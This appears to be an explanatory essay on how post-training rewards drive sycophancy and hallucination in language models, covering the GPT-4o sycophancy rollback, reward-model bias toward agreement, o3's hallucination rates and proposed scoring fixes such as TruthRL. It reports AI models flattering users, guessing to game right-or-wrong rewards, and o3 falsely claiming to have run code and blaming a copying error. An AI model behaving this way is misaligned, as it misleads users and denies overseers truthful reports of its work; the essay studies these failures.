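In that second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

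This diagnosis was less certain than the rest of the account. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have contributed. It published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much the thumbs reward contributed is unknown. OpenAI had seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's account of its own decisions before the launch was more certain. Automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no pre-launch test measured it. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

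The A/B tests were badly suited to catching this fault because the results they counted included thumbs ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of good advice would have done well in them.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for stopping a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, and they had not directly blocked launches. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. OpenAI had announced truthfulness as a benefit of RLHF in 2022, but it was now preparing for the possibility that a routine round of post-training could make a model less honest.

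### The labs' written rules

OpenAI already had a rule against this behaviour. The February 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, told the assistant not to say yes to everything and allowed it to push back politely when a request conflicted with the user's interests. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, uses the GPT-4o update as an example of a model not behaving as its developer promised.

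Anthropic's January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude sets a stricter general standard of honesty. It rules out even white lies and says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It also warns against flattery and encouraging reliance that does not serve the user. In practice, the two documents call for similar behaviour. A model may choose a gentle tone, but it should not change the facts to please someone.

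Labs now measure compliance with such rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that GPT-4o complied on 72% of OpenAI's test prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. These scores cover the whole *Model Spec*, so they are weak evidence about sycophancy in particular. OpenAI had also revised the document since it trained the older models, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers, including its own.

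### One bad reward mix, or RLHF itself?

Defenders of RLHF can reply that OpenAI simply got one mix of rewards wrong. OpenAI's own account supports them, since the version it restored had also gone through post-training with human feedback and was better balanced. Chandna and colleagues likewise distinguish paid annotators' feedback, the usual basis of RLHF, from users' feedback, which they blame for misleading behaviour in deployed systems.

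User feedback could plausibly be worse because someone who clicks thumbs-up is rating an answer to their own question. A user who believes that antibiotics kill viruses brings that belief to the rating, while an independent rater may not share it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

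The thumbs reward cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in three companies' assistants well before OpenAI added that reward. Ordinary reward models have a similar bias toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues collected prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

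This bias also predicted how optimisation would affect sycophancy. The researchers generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others. Across all prompts, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its SFT version.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further than the evidence when it argues that no amount of preference data can solve sycophancy. Its argument is that a rater's choice between two answers leaves out much of what the rater values but still reflects agreement with the user, because agreement is a simple feature. However, the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on most prompts, and Claude 2's reward model improved when simply asked for truth.

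In principle, sycophancy could also be corrected within RLHF. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the antibiotics example the penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels the agreeing answer's lead. They have not trained a model this way. Doing so would require a reliable way to detect when a user is wrong and when an answer endorses the error, but users often imply their beliefs without stating them.

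In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer the clearest evidence on when sycophancy appears. They tested 13 models from five families, ranging from base models to finished chatbots, on multiple-choice questions. The base models already shifted towards an answer that someone endorsed in the prompt, and a professor's endorsement moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. Post-training largely preserved this ranking of sources.

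The results were different when the user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base model did, even on questions where the two had started out equally sure. If the user named an alternative answer instead, the post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right. When the same suggestion came before the question, they followed it on only 12–52%.

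Much of the earlier disagreement arose because researchers were measuring these two different behaviours. Perez and colleagues had tested whether models agree with a view in the prompt, and found that base models do. Sharma and colleagues tested whether models give in to pushback, a behaviour that post-training adds. The distinction does not explain why OpenAI's base models barely agreed with users.

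The results also complicate the case against RLHF. In the two model families with intermediate versions, the models already gave in to pushback after SFT. The next stage, a close relative of RLHF that trains directly on preferences between answers without a separate reward model, reduced the problem in Tülu 3. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at every stage. The training recipe evidently matters a great deal, as defenders of RLHF maintain, but the bias towards agreement is common enough that developers need to test for it and counteract it, whatever their reward mix.

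Good tests for sycophancy are hard to design. Yao and colleagues point out that a user's suggestion changes a model's answer only if its influence exceeds the margin by which the model favors its own choice. Post-training widens that margin by sharpening the model's probabilities, which also harms calibration. A chatbot can therefore look less suggestible merely because it is more confident, and that confidence also makes its wrong answers harder to change. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, none of which checks whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Asking users whether they like a model doesn't test this either, since the people who tried the GPT-4o update before its launch apparently liked it.

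## Reasoning models, hallucination and the reward for guessing

On April 16, 2025, eight days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In OpenAI's tests, they made false claims about people far more often than the older o1 did. RLHF alone does not explain both episodes, because developers train reasoning models largely with a different kind of reward, which encourages false answers in its own way.

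### Rewards for checkable answers

Reasoning models typically train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with known solutions or coding tasks with a set of tests. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the final answer, and reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

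Flattery gets no reward, because no rater compares answers and no reward model predicts what a rater would like. However, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of getting a reward of 1.

Suppose a model guesses on 40% of the questions it can't work out and abstains on the rest, and 10% of its guesses are right. Guessing earns an average reward of 0.1, and abstaining earns 0. With the same drift penalty as in RLHF and a $\beta$ of 0.05, optimal training multiplies the odds of guessing by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4, so the model ends up guessing 83% of the time. Without learning any new facts, it goes from 4% to 8% accuracy on these questions, and its share of wrong answers rises from 36% to 75%.

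RLHF can also teach a model to guess if raters prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. But raters can follow instructions to reward hedging, as InstructGPT's contractors did. A checker that marks answers only right or wrong rewards guessing regardless of what people prefer, unless the developer changes the scoring.

Labs usually combine both kinds of training. OpenAI describes using large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But it has not published the rewards it used for o3, so the claim that checkable rewards caused o3's errors is an inference.

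### What OpenAI reported about o3 and o4-mini

The figures come from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the safety document released with the models. PersonQA consists of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions on varied subjects.

| Model | PersonQA: accuracy | PersonQA: hallucination rate | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: hallucination rate |
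|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and therefore more accurate claims as well as more false ones. It added that the cause needed more research.

The accuracy figures support this explanation but make it less reassuring. If both rates are shares of all questions, as their totals suggest, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% of the PersonQA questions and o3 to only 8%. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, so its additional answers were wrong more often than right. Whether o3 is the worse model depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses less than about 0.7 of the points a right one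 gains, o3 still scores higher.

Willison doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines, since PersonQA was an internal test about which OpenAI had apparently shared no further details. One of the articles he meant, *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), also gave PersonQA hallucination rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. Compared with those rates, o3's 33% was ordinary and o1's 16% was unusually good. The article also cited a test of made-up content in summaries, in which o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, had a rate of 0.8%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4o.

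Reasoning training does not always make models less willing to say "I don't know". In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that they might be using their reasoning to recognise when they didn't know the answer. OpenAI later found that o3 and GPT-4o made major false claims at similar rates in ordinary ChatGPT use with web browsing, with at least one in 22.0% of o3's responses and 20.6% of GPT-4o's.

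### Actions that o3 had not taken

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) that the model often claimed to have done things it could not do. Asked for a large prime number, it said it had generated and tested one with code, although it had no tool for running code. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have run a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Transluce found that other OpenAI reasoning models also made false claims about running code, and did so more often than the company's GPT models.

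Transluce offered several hypotheses but could not test them because it had no access to OpenAI's training. One is that rewards for correct final answers don't encourage a model to admit that it can't solve a problem. Pretending to run code might also help it reach correct answers on some training tasks. Another is that o3 may invent a plausible account when a user asks how it got an answer, because OpenAI removes the chain of thought from the conversation after each reply and the model no longer has its own working.

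Reward seems a poor explanation for some of these inventions. In one case, o3 wrote that it had needed a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. That claim seems unlikely to please a user or improve a test score. But a person given the same task might truthfully say it, which suggests a tendency to imitate human text that later training failed to remove.

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes an early attempt to address such misreporting by training a model to report when it has broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut.

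### Why base models invent facts

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published a more general theory in September 2025. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that some false statements are a statistical consequence of learning to predict text, and that these persist through later training because most tests reward guessing.

The first part of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take an even mix of true statements and random plausible falsehoods, and classify each one using the base model's own probabilities. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

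$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. If the model can't recognise true statements of some kind, it can't reliably produce them.

Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern distinguishes them. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its error rate is about one half and the bound on false output approaches 100%.

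For facts like these, the expected error rate depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training data. That share estimates the proportion of questions that will be about facts missing from that data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact theorem subtracts small corrections, which lower the minimum to about 18% with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration.

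The result applies to base models because training on text prediction drives $\delta$ towards zero. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly. So post-training can remove these errors, but the model would become less calibrated in this sense. The harm from a loss of calibration like GPT-4's therefore depends partly on whether the probability moves to "I don't know" or to a single guess.

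Reasoning can fix some errors that have other causes. The DeepSeek-V3 model answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. However, reasoning cannot produce an unknown person's birthday.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Kalai, Vempala and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, abstaining can never score higher than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. The exception, WildBench, used a 1–10 scale, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up information.

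They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ (the paper misprints it as 2). Setting $t$ to zero removes the penalty and brings back ordinary marking.

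Alignment researchers had discussed the same incentive in 2021, and some school exams have long used negative marking. The proposal is new in stating the threshold in each question's instructions, and in doing so in the main benchmarks, including coding tests. An explicit threshold lets one model adapt to every penalty, whereas under a hidden one, a model that often abstains and a model that often guesses can each be best for some penalty.

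OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared o4-mini with a newer small reasoning model on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model on accuracy, but it would score lower if each wrong answer were penalized by more than about 4% of the credit for a right one. The comparison illustrates how badly accuracy alone can mislead. It does not establish that a change in scoring made the newer model more cautious, because the two models differ in many ways.

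A benchmark measures a finished model without changing it, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers build models to do well on them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the criticism to reward models that favour long, confident answers, which would implicate RLHF as well. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, list RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

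### Would users accept "I don't know"?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, writing in *The Conversation* in September 2025, argued that the proposed fix would ruin ChatGPT as a product. Xing predicted that if a chatbot answered "I don't know" to 30% of questions, users would soon leave for a more confident one. Xing added that estimating uncertainty properly would take more computing power, which is worth paying for in medicine but perhaps not in a free consumer service.

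Benchmark makers also have reason to hesitate, because a developer whose model drops in an accuracy ranking after it stops guessing may advertise a different ranking instead. Kalai and colleagues treat adoption as both a social and a technical problem, and cite a 2025 survey of the field which found that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to catch on. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* observes that there is a huge market for a chatbot that doesn't make things up, yet the industry has only moderately reduced hallucination.

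The objection about users probably overstates how often a good model would have to decline to answer. SimpleQA contains many obscure questions, so a 52% abstention rate there doesn't imply a similar rate in daily use. In OpenAI's measurements of ChatGPT traffic, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained a major false claim, compared with 22.0% of o3's. gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, so it wasn't much less informative. However, both models could search the web for facts they would otherwise have lacked. Users may be less patient with abstentions where searching doesn't help.

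### Changing the reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the guessing theory directly in *TruthRL* by changing only the reward and keeping the model and training method fixed. They did this with two open models of seven and eight billion parameters. Their reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which made answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence. This scheme is close to what Schulman proposed in 2023. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

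They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without documents retrieved to help it, were:

| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| SFT | 28.9% | 71.1% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
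| RLHF | 36.7% | 35.3% | 52.7% | 39.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 60.3% | 39.5% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 56.6% | 19.4% |

Without documents, the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy by less than three points and wrong answers by almost 13, because the model stopped abstaining. With documents, it reduced wrong answers slightly, though far less than TruthRL did. SFT was the most damaging method when the model had to rely on memory, as one would expect from the 2021 argument about imitating better-informed people. RLHF reduced wrong answers on CRAG, but across four benchmarks without documents it raised the average rate of wrong answers from 53.1% to 57.8%. That average was 63.3% with the right-or-wrong reward and 20.5% with TruthRL.

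These results are the best evidence here that the scoring itself produces guessing. They also show that a more cautious model can get fewer questions right. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, TruthRL without documents got 8.2% right, half as many as the right-or-wrong version.

Models can easily learn to abstain too often. R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model to write "I don't know" on questions it got wrong before training. A model trained this way abstained on 91.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, most of which it had been able to solve. A model trained with TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. But when Wei and colleagues raised TruthRL's reward for abstaining to 0.5, the model abstained on 33.7% of the CRAG questions, up from 24.0%, and wrong answers fell by less than four percentage points.

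Another approach keeps the answer and rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues have the model give a confidence $q$ with each answer, and pay

$$c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right, $p$, and its expected reward is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not ensure this, because a model could avoid it by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

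In the experiments, training with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward harmed calibration, while the new reward improved it without reducing accuracy. The method also lets users choose the confidence threshold. For example, someone looking for ideas may want to see a guess with 40% confidence, while a doctor would rather not.

### Guessing in late 2026

The leading labs' models still differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, measures this with its own hallucination rate:

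$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}.$$

| Model | Developer | Tested | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Claude's figure comes from the launch tests in its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Google's at high effort.

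Astra's rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to get right, so it does not mean that 59% of its answers were wrong. Only one model beat Astra on accuracy. PersonQA's rates appear to cover all questions, so the two tests are not comparable. Under the AA-Omniscience formula, o3's 33% on PersonQA would become about 80%, because o3 failed to get 41 of every hundred questions right and answered 33 of those wrongly. o4-mini's 48% would become 75%, a better result than o3's.

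Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. Combined with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, and Carbon about 59% right and 5% wrong. Opus gave more right answers, but Carbon does better whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

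None of the three companies has published enough about its training for anyone to attribute these differences to a particular reward. The doubt about benchmark makers is partly resolved, however, because a widely followed overall index now rewards models for declining to guess. AA-Omniscience is one of the index's nine tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits Argon's rise in the index partly to fewer hallucinations. The doubt about users is harder to settle, because Google had released Argon and Carbon only to selected customers when Artificial Analysis tested them.
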